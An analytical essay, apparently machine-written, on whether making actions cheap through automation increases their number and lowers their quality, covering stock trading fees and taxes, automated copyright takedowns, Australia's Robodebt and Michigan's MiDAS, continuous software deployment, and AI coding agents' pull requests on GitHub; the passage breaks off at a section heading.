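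Investors still pay the spread on commission-free trades, and many brokers take payments from trading firms for sending them customers' orders, which could mean worse prices for the customers. East Carolina University (2024) describes a study which found that small investors' total cost per trade nevertheless fell significantly. Whether investors ended up better off depends on how many more trades they made and how those trades turned out.

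### What a trading program sends to the market

Most stock exchanges keep a list of offers, called an order book. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell shares at a stated price or better, and it stays in the book until somebody accepts it or the sender cancels it. The prices on offer are called quotes. A market order immediately accepts the best quote, which produces a trade. Each order, change, cancellation and trade counts as a message.

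Suppose a firm offers to buy a share at $9.99 and sell it at $10.01, hoping to earn the two-cent difference. If good news makes the share worth $10.20, a faster trader will buy at $10.01 and the firm will lose 19 cents. To avoid this, the firm has to replace both offers whenever relevant news arrives or a related price moves. A person can do that for a handful of companies, while a program can do it for thousands, many times a second, at almost no cost per change.

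*Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) cites testimony that American markets averaged about 5 million trades and quotes a day in 2000. At peak moments in the autumn of 2012, they handled that many in a second. Almost none of this growth came from people deciding to invest. On the Toronto exchange, the researchers identified 94 traders that sent especially many messages, mostly programs posting quotes. On average, each sent about 250,000 messages a day and took part in about 5,000 trades, or one trade for every 50 messages.

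### Automatic quotes in New York

More messages can still be good for investors. On the New York Stock Exchange, a person called a specialist used to publish each share's best quotes by hand. In early 2003 the exchange began replacing this with software that issued a new quote whenever the order book changed. Because the exchange moved shares over in stages, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, could use the timing to separate the software's effect from other changes in the market.

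Message traffic increased and spreads narrowed, particularly for large companies. Firms that posted quotes in those shares also lost less to better-informed traders, presumably because they could update their quotes sooner. People who wanted to buy or sell those shares therefore paid less to do so. However, the automatic quotes also gave human traders faster information, which could have narrowed spreads even without more algorithmic trading.

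### Canada's charge for messages

In April 2012 Canada's market regulator began charging firms for each message they sent, such as an order or a cancellation, as well as for trading. It had previously recovered its costs according to how much firms traded, so a firm that sent and cancelled a million orders paid nothing extra for the computers that monitored them. Malinova and colleagues compared March and April for 248 companies.

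| Average per company | March 2012 | April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per minute | 206.6 | 151.3 |
| Trades per minute | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Size of a trade | $6,200 | $5,700 |
| Value traded per day | $19.3 million | $14.7 million |
| Half the quoted spread, as a share of the price | 0.064% | 0.070% |

Trades fell by only about 10%, while messages fell by more than a quarter. The paper's summary reports a 30% fall in "trades, quotes, and cancellations", which could be misread as 30% fewer trades.

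The fee is very unlikely to have caused all of the nearly one-quarter drop in the value traded. April was probably a quieter month, which would also have reduced the number of messages. But the message-heavy traders' share of all messages fell from 84.4% to 79.5%. Given the daily totals, that means their messages fell by about 31% and everyone else's by about 4%. The fee is the most plausible reason for that difference. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) found a smaller drop of about 20% in high-frequency traders' daily messages.

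Either drop is large for such a small fee. The fee came to about $0.00022 per message in April, so a trader who sent 250,000 messages a day would have paid $55 a day. Malinova and colleagues think uncertainty explains much of the response. The regulator divided up its costs only after the month ended, so traders could not know the price of a message when they sent it, and some may have feared a much larger bill. An elasticity can't be calculated from these figures, because the price of a message had been zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

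The average trade shrank slightly, whereas it should have grown if the fee had made large investors stop splitting their orders. Most of the missing messages seem to have been quotes that firms would otherwise have updated or withdrawn.

Firms that update their quotes less often run a greater risk of trading at an outdated price, so they widen the spread to protect themselves. Spreads rose by about 9%. It is less clear who paid for this. In the 2013 version of the study, small investors did not pay significantly wider spreads when they accepted other people's quotes, but they did worse on the limit orders they posted themselves. *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2012), another version of the study, reports that small investors paid spreads 9% wider. Both versions find that trading became more expensive in the market as a whole.

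### France's tax on buying shares

A message fee falls mainly on programs, but a tax on purchases also falls on the investors who want the shares. In August 2012 France began to charge a 0.2% tax on purchases of shares in French companies worth more than €1 billion. Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, estimate that trading in these shares fell by about 10%. The most actively traded shares were hardly affected, while trading in the others fell by 20%.

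High-frequency traders cut their activity by 35%, although they were effectively exempt. They had fewer investors to trade with, and wider spreads made it less profitable for them to accept other traders' quotes. Their cutback also makes the effect on investors look larger than it was. When one investor sells to a trading firm and the firm sells to another investor a minute later, the market records two trades, although only one investor has replaced another. Turnover corrects for the splitting of orders into smaller trades, but it still counts these shares twice.

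*The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets* (Eichfelder, Noack and Noth, 2022) estimates a much smaller lasting effect, a fall of 2.7 to 3.6% across all the taxed shares, and the evidence for any lasting fall is weak. Parliament had passed the tax in March, so investors had months to buy before it began, and trading dropped sharply in August. The estimate allows for this shift in timing. As with gallbladder operations, a change in timing can look like a change in the total when a study covers only a short period.

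Investors could also keep speculating without paying the tax. It did not apply to shares bought and sold on the same day, or to most derivatives, such as contracts that pay out the change in a share's price without the investor owning the share. If many investors switched to these trades, the fall in share purchases overstates the fall in speculation.

The tax rose from 0.3% to 0.4% in April 2025, which gives a rough idea of how trading responds to the rate. AMAFI's *Financial Transaction Tax* (2025) estimates that trading in the taxed shares fell by about 13% relative to trading in large companies elsewhere in Europe. AMAFI is a French financial industry association that has long opposed burdens on share trading. Its estimate implies an elasticity of about 0.5 with respect to the tax. If the tax made up half the total cost of trading before the increase, the elasticity with respect to that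 total would be about 0.9, close to the figures for the online investors. The similarity may well be a coincidence, because new American tariffs threw markets into turmoil within days of the increase and the estimated fall is not quite statistically significant.

Supporters of such taxes hope to discourage trades based on noise and so steady prices. Colliard and Hoffmann found no evidence that the French tax did this. They found that market quality declined moderately, and considerably more for less active shares, though ownership also shifted towards long-term investors. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk found less trading but no significant change in volatility or in how far a trade moved the price. Eichfelder and colleagues found weak evidence that volatility fell. Overall, the tax seems to have reduced trading without improving the market much or, for the most active shares, harming it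 much.

### When software chooses the trade

On a trading website, the customer still decides on each trade. In 2001, Barber and Odean expected that some websites would trade automatically, and that programs would study investors' past trades and suggest improvements. An AI agent that trades for a customer can do both. It removes the effort of watching prices and choosing when to trade, which remained after phone calls and commissions were gone.

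Having an automated agent place orders could raise or lower turnover. If investors trade too much because placing an order makes them feel in control, some might trade less once the agent does it for them. But a customer who is sure he can beat the market may tell the agent to try, and it can keep trading when a person would get bored or need sleep. A broker that earns money from every order also has little reason to supply an agent that trades rarely.

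The number of trades would be a poor measure of the result, because a program can easily split one purchase into hundreds of trades. Researchers would learn more by offering the agent to a random half of the customers who ask for it, then comparing the two groups' turnover and their returns after costs. They could also compare each customer's returns with those of the portfolio he held on the day he asked, as Barber and Odean did for investors who moved online.

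## Automated takedowns and debt notices: are the extra acts worse?

A false accusation mostly harms the person who receives it, whereas an investor who trades too often loses her own money. Software has made two kinds of accusation almost free to send. Copyright owners use it to tell websites and search engines that a page infringes their rights, and governments have used it to tell people that they were overpaid benefits. The extra notices should be worth less on average to their senders, but they are not necessarily wrong more often. For example, a film studio may gain little from reporting a pirated copy that nobody would ever have found, even if the report is correct.

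### How a copyright notice works

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, protects websites and search engines from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they promptly remove material when the copyright owner complains. The complaint is a short notice that identifies the work, gives the location of the copy and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender swears under penalty of perjury only that she is authorised to act for the copyright owner. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) recommends extending the oath to the claim of infringement.

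Someone whose material a platform removes can send a counter-notice, but the platform then has to wait at least ten working days before restoring it. Search engines don't have to tell a page's owner when they remove a link to the page.

A platform that doubts a notice still has good reason to comply. Suppose a page earns the platform $1, and wrongly refusing to remove it could cost $10,000 in damages. Removing the page is cheaper if the complaint has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being valid. Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen platforms and senders, and four of the platforms said they removed everything they were asked to. At another, senior staff met every two weeks to decide whether to "bet the company" by leaving up material that a sender had wrongly targeted.

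Platforms also have to search for the material named in a notice. One platform told the researchers that its staff would make six attempts to find it, and that 7 to 8% of requests concerned material that wasn't on its servers. Urban and colleagues write that senders face "little or no cost for mistaken takedowns". Automation has therefore saved senders a good deal of work but shifted some of the remaining work to platforms and to the people whose pages they remove.

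### From fewer than a hundred requests to five billion

Google Search received fewer than 100 removal requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to *The Rise of the Robo Notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015). One notice can contain thousands of requests, each usually for a single web address.

| Period | Removal requests to Google Search |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Fewer than 100 |
| 2014 | 345 million |
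| Peak a few years later | More than 1 billion a year |
| About 2022 | A few hundred million a year |
| Year to February 2025 | 3.5 billion |
| 2025 | More than 5 billion |

The later figures come from the news site TorrentFreak, in its review of ten years of Google's data, *Google's Piracy Purge* and *A DMCA "Bot War"*. TorrentFreak gives 250,000 for 2009, but Google's *Transparency for copyright removals in search*, from 2012, said only that the 2009 total was lower than that. The growth is enormous either way.

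Easier sending clearly made this growth possible. Google introduced a web form for search complaints in 2011 and let the heaviest senders submit requests in bulk, while copyright owners hired firms whose programs search for copies and write the notices. Few of these requests can have replaced an older method. Owners can send a notice instead of suing, but they would not have filed 345 million lawsuits. Many owners also complain to Google and to the site hosting the copy at the same time.

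However, the cost of sending doesn't explain the timing of the rise in 2012, when weekly requests to Google went from 400,000 to over 1.5 million within months. Plagiarism Today's *Why Are Google DMCA Notices Skyrocketing?* attributes the increase mainly to Google raising its daily limits on requests from each bulk sender. Some senders had already written their complaints and had backlogs several months long, so the number Google received depended on how many it would accept.

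The total number of takedown requests later fell, although sending them had not become more expensive. TorrentFreak attributes the fall partly to Google's decision to rank pirate sites lower in its search results, which left copyright owners with less to gain from removing a link. TorrentFreak (2021) reports that one leading sender went from more than 3 million requests a week in 2017 to fewer than 30,000.

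The second rise came largely from one firm, Link-Busters, which works for book publishers. It had been sending a few million requests a year. Its total reached one billion in July 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *Link-Busters Sent a Billion DMCA Takedown Requests to Google Search*. In 2025 it sent 3.2 billion, nearly two thirds of all the requests Google received. Its main target was Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books with hundreds of millions of reported addresses. Pirate sites can create new addresses automatically, so automation has increased the number of addresses to report as well as reducing the work of reporting each one.

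Link-Busters seems to have levelled off at about 10 million requests a day, which TorrentFreak describes as an apparent cap. If it is a cap, making requests even cheaper to send would not lead Link-Busters, the largest sender, to send more.

Some smaller platforms told Urban and colleagues that they had avoided web forms because they feared that making notices easier to send would bring far more of them. A few platforms that introduced forms received more notices afterwards, but others saw no significant change. The researchers could not separate the effect of the forms from the general increase in notices.

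### Did the notices get worse?

Google removed 97.5% of the addresses reported to it in the year to November 2012, but only 54% in 2025. Most of the drop comes from requests about pages that Google had not yet listed, which made up about 35% of the 2025 total, rather than from a decline in the quality of requests. Link-Busters and similar firms now find or predict new pirate addresses before Google does, and Google blocks those addresses in advance. Another 8% of requests repeated earlier ones. Google took no action on about 3%, which is close to the 2.5% it left up in 2012.

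Google's decisions are weak evidence that the requests were accurate, though. It almost certainly handles most of them automatically, and it admits in its help pages that it can't always verify them. Somebody has to read the notices and look at the pages they target to find out how many were sound.

Urban and colleagues examined 1,826 takedown requests, drawn at random from 108 million sent between May and October 2013. Nearly all went to Google's web search, and all appeared to be automated. In 4.2%, the page had nothing to do with the work named in the complaint. A request to protect the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*, and one for the television series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. In all, the researchers had some question about the validity of 28.4% of the requests. Often the sender had pointed to a whole page of search results, which made it hard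 to tell what was supposed to be infringing.

The true error rate could be lower than 28.4%, because some questionable requests may be valid and Urban and colleagues did not investigate each one fully. It could also be higher, because they gave senders the benefit of the doubt when the material had disappeared before they could check it, which happened in about a quarter of cases. Google helped fund the work but had no say in the methods or results. Nova Southeastern University's copyright office objected that news reports applied the almost 30% figure to all takedown notices, although the sample consisted almost entirely of complaints to Google. Urban and colleagues had also warned against applying it that broadly.

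They also checked 1,732 requests to Google's image search, where most senders were individuals or small businesses and automation seemed to play a much smaller part. Of these, 70.2% raised serious questions. One woman had sent more than half of the requests, mostly to remove written comments about her that she considered defamatory or threatening, which is not a copyright matter. Even without her requests, the share that raised serious questions was higher than among the automated ones.

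| Problem | Automated web-search requests | Image-search requests, without the heaviest sender |
|---|---|---|
| Any question about validity | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Possible fair use, such as a remix | 7.3% | About 11% |
| Complaint not really about copyright | 2.3% | Almost 17% |

The gap in the first row is modest, and a handful of senders account for much of the image sample. But the figures don't support the idea that people who write their own notices are more careful. Many don't know what copyright covers, or they are angry and use copyright as the quickest way to get something removed. The woman with the grievance sent nearly a million requests to Google's services in six months, so a determined individual can send requests on that scale without a specialist firm.

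An earlier study by Urban and Laura Quilter gives a rough comparison with the years before automation. They read 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, most of them written and sent individually by people. Almost 10% did not meet the legal requirements, and another 31% raised serious questions about the copyright claim. The error rate therefore doesn't seem to have risen as the number of notices grew. But the senders and their targets had changed. By 2013, more than two thirds of requests concerned file-sharing or file-search sites, where even a program that checks poorly will usually be right because so much of the material is pirated.

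A steady error rate still means far more errors when requests rise so much. At 4.2%, about 4.5 million requests in those six months targeted the wrong material. Correct requests probably also became less useful on average. One complaint on behalf of Microsoft targeted the 397th page of a site's search results. The complaint was wrong, but even a correct one about that page would have made little difference to Microsoft.

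### Paying by the notice

Link-Busters is the largest sender by far, yet TorrentFreak says it has a good record for accuracy, apparently because it concentrates on a small group of pirate sites. Enforcity operates on a much smaller scale but has caused far more trouble for Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) says the company's staff processed 838 unusable reports from Enforcity between July and December 2025. The reports were AI-written and concerned material that Automattic did not host, and Enforcity kept sending them after Automattic had repeatedly explained this.

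Automattic suspects that clients pay such firms for each report, whether or not it is valid. If so, bad notices are profitable because the client pays for them and automation makes them cheap to send. Suppose a notice costs one cent to send and only one in twenty leads to a removal. A firm paid ten cents per notice makes nine cents on each, including the nineteen that fail. If the client paid ten cents only for each removal, the firm would earn an average of half a cent per notice and lose money. If each notice took $2 worth of a person's time to write, the firm would not send it under either contract.

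Paying for each removal would not solve the whole problem, because platforms often comply when they are unsure, and a firm could still earn money from false complaints. The client would have to check a sample of the removed pages, or pay less when a complaint proved mistaken. Urban and colleagues similarly recommend that copyright owners choose between monitoring firms partly on their standards of accuracy and human review.

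An increase in notices can even bring a higher share of good ones. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for the first half of 2025 shows that copyright reports about material it hosted rose to 124,872, from 11,508 in the previous six months. Cloudflare acted on 44% of them, up from 12%. If it still acted on only 12% of the first 11,508, it acted on about 47% of the additional reports. One large sender with good information could explain this, and Cloudflare's decision to act doesn't prove that a report was right. But the figures are hard to reconcile with a general rule that notices get worse as their number grows.

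### Meta removes less

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers a test of what happens when automation is reduced. In January 2025 it stopped using automated systems to look for less serious violations of its rules and began waiting for users to report them. It kept automated searches for violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

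Meta reported about 1.6 billion removals for the next three months, down from almost 2.4 billion in the previous quarter. It also reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. If the same was true worldwide, and 15 of every 100 removals had been mistaken before, then for every 100 removals Meta used to make, it now made 67, of which 7 or 8 were mistaken. The 33 removals it gave up would have included 7 or 8 mistakes, an error rate of about 23%, compared with about 11% for the removals it still made.

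On these assumptions, the removals Meta stopped making were about twice as likely to be wrong as those it kept making, as one would expect if automation had extended moderation to weaker cases. But more than three quarters of the removals it stopped making were still correct under Meta's rules. Harmful content also became slightly more common. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the first increase to a burst of such posts in March, and the second partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

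The test has serious flaws. Meta relaxed some of its rules at the same time, so some posts it would once have removed were no longer violations. Spam removals fell especially sharply, and nobody outside the company can check how it counts mistakes. The direction of the changes is plausible, but the 23% estimate depends on combining American and worldwide figures.

### Robodebt

Before it introduced the scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records. Staff chose about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, according to the Royal Commission's overview as reproduced by the blog barnoldlaw (2023). An officer then checked each file and looked for further information. Because of the cost of this work, the government pursued only its best cases.

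Pilots of the new scheme began in 2015, and the online system followed in September 2016. By late that year it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law journal LSJ, about as many as staff had previously reviewed in a year. The pace later fell. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission cites 681,292 reviews under the main programme from early 2017, an average of fewer than 5,000 a week until the scheme stopped in November 2019. At the old rate, staff would have reviewed fewer than 60,000 files in the same time, so more than nine in ten of the reviews were probably extra.

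Robodebt also changed how officials calculated a debt. Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only a total for a longer period. The system divided that total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman has no work for half the year, correctly reports no income and receives benefits. She then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Her annual income is $26,000, so the system records $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and calculates a debt for benefits she was entitled to receive.

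Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often when the recipient agreed that it matched her real earnings. Robodebt applied it automatically unless she supplied other information that the department accepted. The aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on the department's side, according to the part of the Commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, and the expected savings depended on doing so.

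The work shifted to recipients, who, as BTW Media points out, had to find old pay records or ask former employers for them. Someone who had changed jobs often or lost her payslips might not be able to correct the mistake. If she didn't respond, the department could send debt collectors after her or take the money from her tax refund.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and collected over A$750 million, according to SBS. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020 (The New Daily, 2023). These figures don't give an error rate, because some people may have owed money even though averaging was not a lawful way to prove it.

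The extra notices were probably worse than the old ones because the department had moved beyond the files with the strongest signs of overpayment and had stopped checking before it accused people. Dropping the checks was the more serious change, because averaging would produce false debts even among the 20,000 files most likely to involve overpayment. A government could have used the same software to find discrepancies and still paid officers to investigate them, but it would have sent far fewer notices and saved less money.

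Officials faced little immediate blame for sending a false notice. SBS reports that the Australian Public Service Commission later found 97 breaches of the code of conduct by 12 current and former public servants. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. Both inquiries came years after the notices, too late to discourage anyone from sending them.

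### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had gone further than Australia by automating accusations of fraud. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a $47 million system called MiDAS, which replaced human adjudicators. Accusations rose immediately, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) puts the total at 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015.

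A state review found that 93% of the fraud findings it examined were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reports that this figure applies to cases the computer had decided, though people often quote it as the error rate of the whole system. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's later review (2017) covered about 28,000 other cases and had reversed 47.5% of those it examined that year. Staff had apparently played some part in these cases. If so, the error rate was about half as high when people were involved.

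Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the system falsely accused at least 20,000 people while it ran without active human oversight. If the 47.5% rate held for all 28,000 other cases, they would add about 13,300 false findings, bringing the total to roughly 33,000. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the total higher, at about 40,000, but most of the accusations were wrong under either figure.

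No comparable review exists for the years before MiDAS, so nobody can calculate how much accuracy fell. The ease of making accusations was also only part of the problem. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press show that the agency had failed to import data properly, so MiDAS often accused people without the information it needed. A human adjudicator with an incomplete file might have called the claimant or her employer before issuing a finding.

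The agency also had a financial interest in finding fraud, like a monitoring firm that earns money from each notice. A fund made up mostly of fines from fraud claims grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget. Some of that growth may have come before MiDAS, and the figures don't show that anyone tolerated false findings for the money. But the fines gave the state less reason to question a sudden rise in fraud findings.

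### When nobody answers

People who receive a false accusation can in principle correct it, which would reduce the harm from careless notices, but few may do so. Urban and colleagues found no counter-notices in their two samples, and platforms told them that people seldom used them. A platform removes a page unless someone objects, and Robodebt treated an averaged income as correct unless the recipient disproved it. In both systems, the sender benefited when the other person didn't respond, for whatever reason.

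Many people in Michigan did appeal, but the courts could not keep up. FOX 17 (2016) reports that the backlog of unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Claimants and lawyers took time off work to travel to hearings, only to see cases dismissed when they arrived. People falsely accused of fraud waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that governments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the rules that the software applies. It also proposed a public body to audit such systems. An audit could find a fault like income averaging before it affected hundreds of thousands of people. A right of review is less useful on its own, because a department that can send 20,000 notices a week still has little reason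 to check them if most recipients pay without seeking a review.

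## Software releases: can checking keep up with more frequent change?

Someone who receives a false debt notice may spend months fighting it, but an engineer who releases faulty software can often withdraw it within minutes. Partly for this reason, many software companies believe releasing changes more often makes their products safer.

### What a release used to take

Deploying code means putting a new version of a program into service. Programmers build the program by turning their code into something a computer can run, then test it and install it on the machines that serve customers. When people did this by hand, a release could take days, and going back to the previous version could take just as long. So companies saved up changes for months and released them together.

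Today software can build and test each change, install it, and reinstall the old version if something goes wrong. Programmers who practice continuous delivery keep the program ready to release at any moment, while those who practice continuous deployment release each small change as soon as it passes its tests. *The Top 10 Adages in Continuous Deployment* (Parnin, Helms and colleagues, 2017) describes a meeting of companies whose releases ranged from 1,000 a day to one or two a year.

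Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* explains why the company gave up its weekly release. By 2016 its programmers were making more than 1,000 changes a day, and one weekly release could contain 10,000 of them. Coordinating these releases by hand took more work than the company could sustain, so in April of that year it began releasing changes to its website almost continuously.

### A hundred changes at once, or one at a time

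Suppose programmers make 100 changes, and each has a 2% chance of containing a fault that reaches customers. They should expect two faults however they release the changes. If they release all 100 together, the chance that the release contains at least one fault is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If they release the changes one at a time, only 2% of releases contain a fault.

When the big release fails, engineers have to work out which of the 100 changes caused the failure. They can remove half the changes, check whether the fault is still there, and keep halving, which takes about seven rounds if only one change is at fault. Changes can also conflict with each other, and 100 changes make 4,950 pairs, all released on the same day. When changes are released one at a time, the newest is the obvious one to check first. Its author still remembers writing it and can withdraw it without disturbing the other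 99.

Say it takes three hours to end a fault in the big release and 15 minutes in a small one. Two faults then cause six hours of trouble in the big release, but only half an hour in small ones. The company could make twelve times as many changes, one at a time, before the trouble returned to its old level. This cannot happen in the simple threshold model, where every act does a fixed amount of harm. Supporters of continuous delivery argue that frequent release reduces the harm per act, possibly faster than the number of acts grows.

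The benefit of a small release depends on engineers noticing the fault quickly. If a change leaks customers' data and nobody finds out for a month, its small size helps little. The company may also be able to withdraw the whole big release at once. Customers would then suffer no longer than they would with a small one, but 98 good changes would be delayed.

The share of releases that fail, a popular measure, can be misleading. In this example, it drops from 87% to 2% even though the programmers have made the same number of mistakes.

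### Facebook and OANDA

*Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) examines Facebook's records from 2008 to 2014, when its programming staff grew twentyfold and its code fiftyfold. Each programmer released an average of 3.5 updates a week, and half the updates changed no more than 33 lines. Staff logged more than 4,750 failures and graded them by severity. The trend lines imply that months with 10,000 more deployments had about 4 more critical failures, 13 more of medium priority and 61 more of low priority.

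Facebook had more failures as it released more, but few of the extra ones were serious. The team that handled releases did not grow, mainly because it automated its work. When output per programmer rose sharply in 2009 and early 2010, urgent fixes became more common, and the company gave up some output to restore quality.

The study had no comparable version of Facebook that released once a month, so the records can't show what slower releases would have done. Several of the researchers also worked at the two companies. The researchers claim only that continuous deployment did not stop a growing company from keeping up its output and quality.

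OANDA, a currency-trading company with about 80 programmers, allows a closer comparison because it also supplied its trading system to large banks, which didn't allow continuous updates. Each release to a bank contained thousands of changes, needed far more testing and made everyone anxious. Faults were harder to trace, and programmers resented fixing code they had already replaced in OANDA's own version. Bugs that the banks thought minor went unfixed for many months. This fits the argument well, but Savor and colleagues describe only experiences here, without failure counts.

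One release lost OANDA a significant amount of money within seconds. Automated tests had found the fault beforehand, but staff ignored the results because the tests raised so many false alarms. Senior managers first wanted more layers of approval and a separate testing team, but the engineers persuaded them to fix the tests instead and make the results part of every release decision.

Facebook had about 5% of its engineers building and maintaining release tools, and OANDA had 15%. Automation made each release cheap only after the companies had spent heavily on checking and reversing releases.

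### Firefox and the industry surveys

In 2011 Mozilla began releasing its Firefox browser every six weeks instead of roughly once a year. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the change. Users did not run into significantly more bugs, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but the browser tended to crash sooner after people opened it.

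Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues (2013) found in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* that after Mozilla moved to rapid releases, it stopped running its whole set of tests for each one and concentrated on the riskiest features. Mozilla also found it harder to keep up a large community of volunteer testers, so it hired more contractors. Quality seems to have held up, but partly because Mozilla paid for more checking.

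Surveys cover many more companies in much less detail. The 2014 *State of DevOps* survey, quoted in *Pragmatic Continuous Delivery* (Sizovs, 2016), found that high-performing organisations deployed code 30 times as often as low performers, with 50% fewer failures. If that means each release was half as likely to fail, the high performers still had 15 times as many failed releases. Those failures may have been much smaller, but the percentage doesn't measure their size. Frequent releases and fewer mistakes may also both result from having good engineers, without either causing the other.

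### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that handled certain orders, and nobody checked the eighth. It still held an old function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the new code reused the setting that switched it on. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders because it did not register that they had already been filled.

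Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading began, but nobody treated them as alarms. While the losses mounted, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which reactivated the old function on those servers too.

People who want slower releases can point to the missing second check. Supporters of continuous delivery can answer that a person installed this code by hand, and that an automatic installer would probably have put the same code on all eight servers. The case is clearer evidence against acting fast without a working way to stop. Knight could send orders in thousandths of a second but needed most of an hour to stop sending them, and removing the faulty code could not reverse the millions of trades it had already made.

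### How many changes AI agents add

GitHub is the largest website for storing and sharing code, and each project on it has a repository. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit and proposes adding them to the project by opening a pull request. Others can comment on the proposal before someone merges (accepts) or closes it. An AI agent can do everything up to the merge, and sometimes the merge too.

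In April, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said the site had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week (Willison, 2026). That would be 14 billion a year, or fourteen times as many. But GitHub's annual report in October counted 34.3 billion commits in the year to September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). The April figures must use a narrower definition of a commit. By the October count, commits rose less than threefold over the year, although September 2026 alone had more than five times as many as September 2025.

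Pull requests give a better idea of whether agents are replacing human work or adding to it. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. These figures imply rough totals for the pull requests that agents didn't start.

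| Pull requests opened | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Started by an agent | About 18 million | 110 million |
| All pull requests | About 108 million | Up to 275 million |
| The remainder | About 90 million | Up to 165 million |

If agents had only taken over existing work, the amount of work not attributed to them would have shrunk. It seems to have grown considerably, which favours the release view. But GitHub counts only agents it can detect, so some of this work was done by agents it missed. New customers also joined, and some people may now divide their work into more pieces, like the retirement savers who split their trades. GitHub credits better models and tools, among other things, without singling out a cause.

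*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) cites a programmer who submitted 164 pull requests in three days with an agent, after submitting 176 in three years without one. This extra activity is hard to explain away, but pull requests are only proposals, and the count doesn't show whether the 164 were worth having.

The growth has strained GitHub. According to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*, the company began planning for ten times its capacity in October 2025 and had decided by February that it needed thirty times. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that GitHub added 4 million processor cores during 2026.

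Breakdowns have not risen steadily with traffic, though. GitHub (2026) reported nine incidents of degraded service in May, six in June, eight in July, five in August, two in September and eight in October. These counts don't measure severity. On 23 April, a fault in the tool that merges queued changes silently undid earlier changes in customers' projects. Brightmoor (2026), in *Ninety million pull requests*, notes that the fault took three and a half hours to detect, and was found only because customers complained. Brightmoor blames poor monitoring rather than the volume of work.

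### Are agents' changes small?

The case for frequent release depends on changes being small, but agents tend to make bigger ones. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, studied 128,018 projects and found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than those people made alone. Rojas reports that 87% of agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

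When writing code is slow, programmers have a reason to keep changes short. An agent can write 2,000 lines as easily as 50, and a programmer who releases all 2,000 together is making big releases again, even if she releases every day. DORA's 2024 survey suggested that this was already happening. Organisations that used AI more had less stable releases, and the researchers suspected that their changes had grown. In the 2025 survey, AI use was now associated with faster delivery, but still with less stability. Both surveys relied on people's reports about their own organisations.

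Reviewers seem to resist large changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, and merged the larger ones less often whichever agent had written them. Common reasons for rejection were that the pull request duplicated other work, failed its tests, or was abandoned by its reviewers. An abandoned pull request may be good but have arrived when nobody had time to read it.

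The agents are improving, and people may be getting better at using them. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) looked at a million repositories that it considered critical. Between October 2025 and May 2026, contributions co-authored by an agent rose from 2% to 10% of the total, while the rejected share fell.

### Tests that the agent writes itself

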